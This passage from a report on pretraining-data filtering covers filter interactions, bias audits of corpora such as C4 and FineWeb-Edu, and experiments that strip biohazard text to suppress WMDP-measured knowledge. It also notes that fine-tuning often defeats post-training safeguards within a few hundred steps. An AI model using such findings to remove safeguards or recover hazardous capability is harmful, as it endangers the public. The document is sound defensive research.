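The second set has three rules. Applied separately, the rule against documents in which few lines end with punctuation removed 10.14% of tokens, the rule against documents with many duplicated lines removed 12.47%, and the rule against documents made up mostly of short lines removed 3.73%. Together they would have removed 26.3% if they never rejected the same text, or 24.3% if they were independent. They actually removed about 22%, so they overlap somewhat more than they would by chance. A list of menu items,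 for instance, can have both short lines and no punctuation.

Hugging Face's design of these rules also depended on the earlier stages. It chose the thresholds by comparing a 2013 crawl deduplicated by itself with the poorer text that remained after it deduplicated all the crawls together. The rules therefore target whatever distinguished that poorer text.

The share of pages that a stage is reported to remove also depends on its position in the chain, since a page that three filters would reject counts only toward the first one's share. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from text extraction. The tool jusText discards pages that lack common function words, so at first it keeps less than other tools. But after the later filters and deduplication, the pipeline that used jusText had kept a higher proportion of useful text.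 A developer who compared the tools right after extraction would have concluded that jusText preserves less.

FineWeb's counts do not show how much good text was wrongly removed, because they cover good and bad text together. Hugging Face judged each stage by whether it improved benchmark scores. The token counts also do not show how much distinct text survives, because a page can recur in many crawls. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a web corpus that Nvidia built, reports that FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens fall to about 0.2 trillion when near-duplicates across crawls are discounted.

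### Rules and classifiers at odds

Su and colleagues checked whether the usual rule-based filters remove text that a quality classifier would keep. They extracted and deduplicated the text of 13 crawls, scored it with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and counted documents scoring 3 or more as high quality. They then applied a standard set of rules and a small language model that rejects text unlike Wikipedia and books.

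| | All tokens | High-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | 1,804 billion | 127 billion |
| After the rules | 1,380 billion | 104 billion |
| Share removed | 23.5% | 18.1% |

The rules removed 18% of the text that the classifier rated highly and 24% of the rest. Judged by the classifier's ratings, the rules were only slightly better than random deletion. In an ordinary pipeline the classifier runs last, so it never scores the text that the rules remove.

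The classifier has its own biases, so its approval of a text does not prove that the rules were wrong to discard it. To test the rules, Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was 54.1% with the rules applied to all text, 55.5% with no rules, and 57.5% with the rules applied only to low-scoring text. Average accuracy on the other benchmarks was 60.9%, 60.3% and 60.6%, respectively. Each setting had only one model, so small differences mean little, but the discarded text seems to have helped on MMLU and at worst made no difference elsewhere. Nvidia now exempts high-scoring documents from the rules.

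Quality classifiers also disagree with one another. On one crawl from 2021, Su and colleagues compared the documents that the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers would select:

| Selected by | Documents | Share of all selected |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
| DataComp-LM only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

A pipeline that kept only documents approved by both the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers would lose 78% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 84% of DataComp-LM's. Only 368 websites were among the top thousand sources, by document count, for both selections. Britannica and NASA were near the top for FineWeb-Edu, and LiveJournal and fanfiction.net for DataComp-LM.

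The two selections still overlap more than they would by chance. Across the 13 crawls, the DataComp-LM classifier selected about 11% of all tokens. If its choices were independent of FineWeb-Edu's, it would have selected roughly 11% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, but it selected 22%. The comparison is approximate because one figure counts tokens and the other counts documents.

Nvidia ranked the documents in its own corpus with three classifiers and gave each document the highest of its three rankings, so one high ranking was enough for a document to be selected. The classifiers separately rated 9%, 11% and 14% of the text as high quality. Together they admitted 25%, somewhat less than the 30% that independent classifiers would have admitted. Models trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4% on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.0% to 58.4% for models trained on the three separate selections.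 Combining the classifiers this way more than doubled the supply of text compared with the average single classifier, without lowering the average score on these benchmarks.

### Running a hazard filter on filtered text

A developer may run a hazard filter on a downloaded corpus that has already been through a quality filter. The base rate of hazardous documents among those that survived the quality filter can differ greatly from the base rate on the web.

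Suppose 0.1% of the documents in a crawl are hazardous, and a quality pipeline keeps 1.4% of all documents, as the DataComp-LM pipeline did. If the hazardous documents are clear technical explanations, the pipeline might keep 14% of them, ten times the average rate, and they would then make up 1% of the finished corpus. If they are untidy forum posts, it might keep only 0.14% of them, and they would make up 0.01%.

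The hazard filter from the earlier precision example, with 95% recall and a 1% wrongful-removal rate, would have 9% precision on the raw crawl. On the finished corpus, its precision would be 49% in the first case and about 1% in the second, solely because of how the quality pipeline treated hazardous text.

A filter's error rates probably also change when another filter runs before it. A quality filter that favours explanatory prose leaves a corpus with a larger share of harmless technical writing, the text a hazard filter is most likely to mistake for hazardous content. The quality filter may also remove the slang and broken sentences that hide hazardous content from a classifier, which would make the hazard filter's recall look better on the finished corpus than it would be on the web.

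These figures stop being valid when the quality filter changes. A developer who loosens it to get more training text lets in kinds of documents that nobody has tested the hazard filter on. Reusing an old hazard filter, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, creates the same problem if the rest of the pipeline has changed since.

### From a filtered model to the next filter

Filters can also influence each other across generations of models. A model trained on a filtered corpus may grade web pages, and a small classifier learns to imitate those grades. The classifier then selects the corpus for a newer model, which can in turn grade pages for the next classifier.

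Meta described part of this loop when it said, in a passage that Hugging Face quotes, that it "used Llama 2 to help build the text-quality classifiers" for Llama 3. Hugging Face then had Llama 3 grade pages for FineWeb-Edu, and other developers have trained models on that corpus. Su and colleagues see the loop as an advantage and call it a "flywheel", in which better data produces better models, which then produce better filters and synthetic text.

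Each generation of filters in the loop starts again from the crawl, so retention rates don't multiply as they do in a chain. In the earlier example, one filter cut the share of practical advice on forums from 1% to about 0.2%. A second filter with the same preferences, run on the filtered corpus, would cut it to about 0.04%. But if the next generation applies those preferences to a fresh crawl, the share is about 0.2% again. The loss would grow only if the new teacher graded forum posts more harshly than the old one did, perhaps because it had learned from so few of them.

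### Fingerprints that survive training

The loop can work this way only if a model carries some trace of how developers filtered its corpus. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, found such traces. They trained a classifier with 160 million parameters to tell whether a text came from DataComp-LM's corpus, FineWeb-Edu or RefinedWeb, an older corpus filtered mainly by rules. It was right 89.76% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

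They then had three language models, each trained on one of these corpora, write 8,192 texts apiece from a single starting token. The classifier had never processed any text from these models, yet it matched 89.15% of the texts to the right corpus.

Instruction tuning weakened the fingerprint but did not erase it. In a test with only RefinedWeb and the DataComp-LM corpus, accuracy was 99.0% on the original documents, 97.4% on text from the base models and 89.1% on text from their instruction-tuned versions, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters for the loop because the models that grade web pages are usually instruction-tuned.

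Much of the fingerprint comes from formatting rather than quality filters. The tool that extracted DataComp-LM's text inserts many blank lines, which makes the corpus easy to recognise. Mansour and Heckel also tested their classifier on C4 and FineWeb, two corpora built with broadly similar rules. Its accuracy at telling them apart fell from 87% to 72% when the formatting was removed, and to 66% when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts with little formatting.

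Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu better measures a quality classifier's own contribution, because the two datasets differ only in the last filtering stage. Accuracy at telling the two apart was 78%, against 50% for guessing. Mansour and Heckel did not test whether this particular difference persists in text written by models.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained on the models' output identified the source model 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. For models that differed only in their random seed, it did so 46.1% of the time. Some of what makes a model recognisable therefore comes from its training run rather than its corpus. This does not undermine the 89.15% result, because Mansour and Heckel trained their classifier on the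 original documents, so it could not have learned any particular model's quirks.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the unprompted writing of models trained on three corpora, including RefinedWeb, with samples of those corpora. Features of the models' writing correlated with those of the samples, most strongly for web text and least for books.

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) found a weaker version of the effect in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They trained each model on a different collection of chat logs to imitate the human side of conversations with chatbots. A classifier trained on the real logs identified which of two collections a model had learned from with 59.3% to 75.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

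When the imitation users brought the same mathematics problems to the same assistant, the assistant's success rate ranged from 9.6% to 26.8%, depending on which logs the imitation user had learned from. Habits that a model inherits from its training data can therefore distort measurements made with that model, though asking for help is a different task from grading web pages.

### The link that is still an inference

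Experiments support two parts of the loop. Filtering leaves a recognisable mark on a corpus, and a model trained on that corpus reproduces the mark when it writes. Developers also report using language models to label data for new filters. The claim that the mark changes those labels is still an inference. Mansour and Heckel had their models write text but not grade it, and a model that writes like an encyclopedia could still recognise a useful forum post.

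The effect may not be large, because people write the grading instructions, and these may matter more than the teacher's tendencies. A stronger teacher may also recognise useful content that a weaker one missed, as Nvidia expects. However, a teacher trained on little informal text may be worse at judging it, and later teachers may repeat its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Replacing one leading model with another may therefore correct fewer labelling errors than a developer hopes.

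The loop may also run through the web. Hugging Face counted words and phrases that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in successive crawls. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. This suggests that later crawls contain more machine-written text, though the count can't identify which pages a model wrote. DataComp-LM's classifier learned partly from answers that language models wrote, so it may favour machine-written pages, but this too is untested.

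A direct test of the loop would need two teachers that differ only in how their training text was filtered. Both would grade the same web pages under the same instructions, and researchers would check whether each teacher gave higher grades to the kinds of text its own filter had tended to keep. Repeating the test with models trained on the text selected using each teacher's grades would show whether the difference grows, shrinks or stays the same.

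## What audits have found missing from filtered corpora

A published corpus contains only the documents that passed its filters, so anyone can search it for spam or abuse that a filter wrongly kept, but not for documents that a filter wrongly removed. If the corpus contains little writing by quilters, a filter may have rejected their pages, or quilters may not write much on the web. To tell which, an auditor needs the removed text, the filter's scores for it, or a copy of the filter to run on other text.

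Benchmarks seldom reveal the loss, because some of the best known resemble the text that filters keep. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search of samples from four corpora for 13-word sequences that also appear in any of 12 benchmarks. For nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of questions matched text in any sample. The other three, BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, matched most often in FineWeb-Edu. The matches came from encyclopedic passages, not leaked answers.

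A filter can remove a kind of text without lowering benchmark scores if the benchmarks don't contain that kind of text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. Common benchmarks draw on video captions and academic exams, which are unlikely to include AAL.

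### Corpora open to audit

The easiest corpus to audit is C4, which Google built from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published it in three versions:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English text, otherwise unfiltered | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except a list of banned words | 395 million | 198 billion |
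| All filters (C4 itself) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list alone accounts for the difference between the last two rows. It removed 30 million documents, which made up 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the kept ones about 430, presumably because a longer document has more chances to contain a banned word.

RedPajama-V2 lets researchers audit what a stricter pipeline would have removed, because its developers did little filtering and stored the results of common filtering rules alongside its 20.8 billion documents.

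Some developers publish how many documents they removed but not the documents themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents and the share that each set of rules removed. Rules on length removed about 40% of the pool, and rules on symbols removed another 22%. Readers can see from these figures which rules removed the most, but not what the removed documents were about.

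Developers of closed models publish less about their training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) examined 55 technical reports for descriptions of how developers removed harmful text. It found none for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that recent reports disclose less than those of a few years ago. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the origins of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque". The audits therefore cover open corpora and filters that researchers could download or rebuild.

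### What a list of banned words removed

The word list used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removes any document that contains even one word on the list, such as "sex". This is cruder than any classifier, but the removed documents are known exactly.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that C4's blocklist had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% may still include harmful documents, because the list also targets hateful and obscene language and the researchers characterised clusters rather than individual documents.

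The researchers also searched for 22 expressions that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be missing from C4. When the researchers read a sample of 50 documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed topics such as same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was therefore the sort of text the list was meant to catch, though 50 documents give only a rough estimate.

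The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable variety of English, using a detector that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English (their term for AAL) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

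Deas and colleagues repeated part of this count with the same detector. They found 447,032 AAL documents in the version of C4 without the word list and 280,604 in C4 itself, a loss of 37%. But AAL made up only 0.11% of documents even before the word list removed any, so most of its scarcity must come from the crawl, C4's other filters or the detector's failure to recognise it.

The detector is also often wrong about the documents it flags. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to judge 1,054 texts that the detector had classified as AAL, most of them from C4.

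| Detector's probability that a text is AAL | Share in which readers found features of AAL |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 23.0% |

The detector was least accurate when it was most confident. Many of the texts it mislabeled as AAL were lists of search terms or of musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% loss that Dodge and colleagues reported therefore includes some keyword spam, and the rate for genuine AAL could be higher or lower.

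Deas and colleagues also ran a tool that recognises 17 grammatical constructions, such as the missing verb in "he at home", and found that all 17 were less frequent in C4 than in the version without the word list. This gives some independent support for a real loss, but they ran the tool only on documents that the first detector had given at least a moderate probability of being AAL.

The AAL that remained in C4 was often a poor sample of how people speak. The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. At least 12% of the documents that the detector classified as AAL shared eight-token sequences with hip-hop lyrics. The readers rated 28.9% of the remaining AAL texts as inappropriate for a language model to produce, although they seldom agreed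 about which ones. The rate was higher before the word list was applied, so the list removed some of the text it was meant to remove.

### Topics, jobs and places

Unlike a word list, a quality classifier scores the whole document. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing such a classifier favours. They used an open imitation of WebText, because the original is unavailable, and scored 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers.

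School newspapers suit this purpose because the articles belong to one genre and each school has a known location. For 968 schools, the researchers compared the average score with census figures for the surrounding area. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant:

- A school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county.
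- Each doubling of the median home value in the school's ZIP code added 1 point.
- A 17-point rise in the share of local adults with a degree also added 1 point.

These factors, together with school size and type, explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores.

An article's subject mattered far more. In a second regression, on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The regression on schools did not include topics, so it is unclear whether rural students scored lower because of how they wrote or because they wrote about different things.

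A gap of 7 points may still noticeably change the corpus. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, with OpenAI's setting of α = 9, an article that scores 0.37 is 46% more likely to be kept than one that scores 0.30. Gururangan and colleagues reported scores but not how many articles a filter would have removed, so the actual effect is unknown. Their sample also excludes schools without a website, and the census figures describe neighbourhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles.

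Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, looked more directly at who wrote the pages by using what people say about themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, and one other page from each site. From the "about" pages, software extracted the site's main topic, its location and, for individuals, their occupations and other social roles. The researchers then ran ten filters on the other pages. Six were quality filters and four were language identifiers set to keep English.

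For most of the filters they tried two settings, one that removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and one that kept only the highest-scoring tenth. A filter that was indifferent to occupation would remove about 10% of every group in the first case and keep about 10% in the second. The four classifiers with reference sets were far from indifferent:

| Reference set | Kept most often at the strict setting | Removed most often at the mild setting |
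|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

The preferences follow from the reference sets. Reddit users link to a lot of news and technology, and Wikipedia has many articles on prizewinners and composers. Pages that used more of an occupation's own vocabulary scored even higher if the filter already favoured that occupation. For the lowest-scoring occupations, such vocabulary didn't help and sometimes lowered the score. The filtered training data would probably contain plenty of journalism and comparatively little about roof inspection.

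The evidence that filters favour the powerful is mixed. Every filter kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. Occupations with higher prestige scored slightly better on the model-based quality filters, but a country's gross domestic product had no significant relationship with its scores.

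Location mattered most for the language identifiers, although all the pages had already passed one English test. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a topic dominated by product listings, which scored badly everywhere. But pages from Asia still had the lowest scores on all four identifiers when topic and length were held constant. Some contained foreign names that the software misidentified as another language. Others gave the same text in English and Chinese, and the software scored the page as a whole.

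Filters with similar purposes did not always agree. The four language identifiers ranked the 50 topics in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.87, but two quality filters based on Wikipedia had a correlation of only 0.38. One was a classifier, and the other measured how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia could predict a page. The language-model filter agreed much better with a language identifier (0.86) than with the classifier, so in practice it partly tested whether a page contained ordinary English sentences.

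Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, while real pipelines run several in sequence. Their starting data also excluded any English page that fastText gave a probability of 0.5 or less of being English. If that language filter wrongly removed pages from some regions, the audit understates the regional differences.

### African American Language under stricter filters

Deas and colleagues counted AAL documents in 12 open corpora, using the same detector as before. The proportions below come from full counts for C4 and FineWeb-Edu and from large samples for the others.

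| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DataComp-LM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Most of these corpora differ in several ways, so filtering may not explain their order. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison because they differ only in the educational classifier. By the composition formula, a document the detector classified as AAL was about one-thirtieth as likely to pass that classifier as the average FineWeb document.

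Some of this drop is surely intended, because Hugging Face wanted school-level lessons and song lyrics don't qualify. The ratio is also uncertain because the detector mistook some texts, such as lists of musicians' names, for AAL. If the educational filter rejected those texts more readily than real AAL, the true loss was smaller than thirtyfold. If it rejected them less readily, the loss was larger. The native speakers judged texts only from C4 and the version of it without the word list, so their judgements don't show which happened.

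To isolate the effect of filtering, Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on texts from RedPajama-V2. A dialect detector had classified half the texts as African American Language (AAL) and half as White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. The filters included the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, a language identifier, a toxicity classifier and several methods in which a large language model rates the text.

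The AAL texts had lower average scores on 13 of the 16 filters, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier. The exceptions included two filters with Wikipedia in their reference sets, which is odd because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL. However, at least two other filters that learned from Wikipedia scored AAL lower.

This experiment has the same weakness as the counts, but worse. The researchers used only texts to which the detector gave a probability of at least 0.8, and human readers of C4 had confirmed less than a third of the texts in that range. The AAL texts were also about a third shorter than the others, and both Gururangan's and Lucy's groups found that most quality classifiers score longer documents higher. A lower average score also does not show how many texts would fall below a particular threshold.

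A second experiment used AAL from more reliable sources: tweets, hip-hop lyrics, and transcripts of recorded conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Because the experiment had no comparable texts in White Mainstream English, it cannot measure bias against AAL, but it does show that scores within AAL vary by genre. The relatively high scores for transcripts do little to keep AAL in a web corpus, since few people post transcripts of ordinary conversation.

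### Mentions of women and minorities

Other audits follow the people a text mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 web pages each from Common Crawl and used software to find the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Wikidata supplied each person's gender and origin. The researchers divided the people into Western and "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then measured what share of the mentions each of seven filters removed. Five of the filters gave these results:

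| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

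Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that filters against harmful text remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The effect on the corpus is small, because these filters remove little. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions. C4's word list reduces this to 21.2%, while the quality classifier based on Reddit links raises it to 24.7%. A pipeline that used both would probably leave women with a larger share of the mentions than they had in the crawl.

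Part of the loss also reflects the filters' purpose. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Other removals were mistakes. The phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which is supposed to contain hate speech.

The harm filters mostly flagged different text. Profanity-check, another toxicity classifier, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. The quality classifiers did not make up for what the harm filters missed. The one based on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

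This audit covers only people well known enough to have an entry in the database, and a sentence about a famous woman may have been written by anyone. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how filters treat women's own writing.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied any mention of a gender identity or nationality, not just famous names. They ran four harm filters on sentences from about 100,000 English web documents. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans.

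The researchers calculated these rates only over sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates don't measure how much of the text about a group each filter would remove. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention a group, the four filters together flag 100 of them, and the word list flags 77 of those 100. The published rate would be 77%, but the word list would remove less than 1% of the mentions. The figures show which filter flags the most sentences about each group, but not which group loses the most text.

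The Central American result may also depend on a small number of pages, since the analysis included any region with at least 50 sentences. A fastText toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of the same material, while another classifier, HateBERT, flagged only 0.4%.

This audit checked whether the removals were justified, which most of the others did not. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters' precision on ordinary web text could be quite different. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions.

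The researchers also looked for text that the filters had wrongly kept. They ran three guardrail models, which normally screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. Many of these sentences concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters were not designed to detect. However, one guardrail placed 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which most of the filters do target.

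Similar differences appear when the filter judges images. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. They ran it on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web and kept the top 30%, as the developers of the DataComp image dataset had done. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions that mentioned other identities, although OpenAI had not trained CLIP to detect offensive text. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all captions.

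Face-recognition software classified 42.1% more of the unfiltered portraits as male than as female. After filtering, the difference rose to 63.9%. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, meaning that the filter keeps a smaller share of images from groups already scarce in the crawl. The pattern did not hold for every group. When they sorted faces by race with a different method, images classified as White were the most common but passed the filter less often than those classified as Black or Latino.

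Software guessed all these group labels, and the researchers caution that the differences need not come from how CLIP treats a group. Some websites have better captions than others, and those websites may also show different groups of people.

### Reliable news and unreliable news

Few audits consider whether filters remove accurate information. Gururangan and colleagues came closest when they ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The score distributions of the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from unreliable sites may have been accurate, but a filter that detected truthfulness should still have scored the two groups differently.

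The filter's scores also matched other judgements of merit poorly. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended much more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far above those on whether it is best to travel in a group, probably because the travel question invites personal stories. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

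These results concern accuracy and merit in general, not particular subjects. Lucy and colleagues measured losses by topic, but a topic such as "home, homes" contains both advertisements and practical knowledge. None of these audits listed facts or techniques and checked how many of the pages explaining them survived filtering.

### What the different methods can establish

Comparing a corpus before and after filtering, as Dodge and colleagues did, shows how the filter treated real text. But labelling hundreds of millions of documents requires an automatic detector. If the detector is correct only about a quarter of the time, even an exact count of removed documents gives only a rough idea of what was lost.

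Running a copy of a filter on text with known origins avoids much of that problem. Gururangan and colleagues knew which school had published each article, and Lucy and colleagues had descriptions in the authors' own words. But a rebuilt filter may differ from the original, and school newspapers are not a sample of the web. Stranisci and Hardmeier followed named people through a crawl, which combines real web text with fairly reliable labels. This method works only for people in a database and doesn't show who wrote the text.

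None of these designs holds content constant while changing only the group or dialect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came closer for encyclopedic style by scoring the same page before and after rewriting. Without a similar comparison, a lower score for AAL could reflect its grammar, its subject matter, its length or the websites where people post it. The cause doesn't change what ends up in the corpus, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the filter.

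The audits also don't show how much these exclusions change what a large model knows. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on filtered text would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train models to test this. A model could lose many medical pages and still learn the same medicine from the rest. Lost dialect text is harder to replace, because the removed documents are themselves examples of what the model would have to learn. Mohri and colleagues trained models with and without filtering, but they measured how well the models predicted general text, which could hide a large loss in a small category.

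C4 would allow a direct comparison, since both versions are public and differ only in whether the word list was applied. Deas and colleagues name T5 as a model trained on C4, but they name no model trained on the version without the list.

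## What a stronger model learns from text that slips through

Audits of filtered corpora mostly look for text that a filter wrongly removed. But a hazard filter can also wrongly keep documents, which the model then trains on. How much it learns from them depends partly on the model. A few articles on a forbidden subject may teach almost nothing to a model that needs hundreds of examples to pick up a fact, but a good deal to one that needs two or three.

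### Why leftovers may matter more as models grow

Larger models generally learn from fewer examples. Shilov and colleagues therefore warn that even small amounts of mislabelled text could give a large model dangerous capabilities.

The amount of leftover text also tends to grow with model size, because developers train larger models on more text. In the earlier example, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues missed about 82,000 target documents, or roughly 100 million tokens if they were of average length. On a corpus ten times as large, it would miss ten times as many, so a larger model would train on more leftover text and might also learn more from each document.

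Text that slips through a filter doesn't have to be well written to teach a model something. Mohri and colleagues found that even documents with shuffled words helped a model they trained. A large model could still learn from a rambling forum post that a hazard filter missed.

An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained it on English web pages, but a few contained scraps of French, such as quoted phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that the model still learned enough to produce basic French when suitably prompted. Radford helped develop GPT-2.

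A filter that judges whole pages would have had no reason to reject these pages, since they were in English. But basic French is easier to learn from scraps than a technical procedure is. The scraps repeat the same common words and grammar, whereas a procedure consists of many specific facts, each of which may appear on only a few pages. The example shows that a model can learn something from text a filter misses, but not that it can gain expertise that way.

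### A filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology filter by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in the final one. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered with either the keyword list alone or the list followed by the ModernBERT classifier.

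They then tested each model on the multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options side by side.

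| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average on hazardous knowledge | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

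Filtering lowered the average score on hazardous knowledge from 39.7% to about 30% and left general ability nearly unchanged. The general average rose in three of the four filtered models. The largest rise came mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason for a biology filter to improve that score, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

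All four filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the cloze test. On multiple choice they scored 9 to 12 points above guessing, so filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage on that test. The remaining advantage could come from documents the filter missed, knowledge of ordinary biology, or tricks for spotting the right option that the researchers had not managed to exclude.

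The scores may be low because the filters left very little target text in the corpus, or because they left a good deal and a 6.9-billion-parameter model could not learn much from it. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards the first explanation when they infer from the scores that recall was high enough. But without a separate measurement of recall, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. If it is the second, a larger model that learns better could learn from the same corpus what this one missed.

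Further training gives some evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge of the removed subject. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text from that subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining often fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous knowledge.

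Even the unfiltered model was not very capable. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the standard version of the WMDP test, and they note that other open models of similar size do better. A filter has less to suppress when the model would have learned only a little of the subject anyway.

### Removing medicine by document and by token

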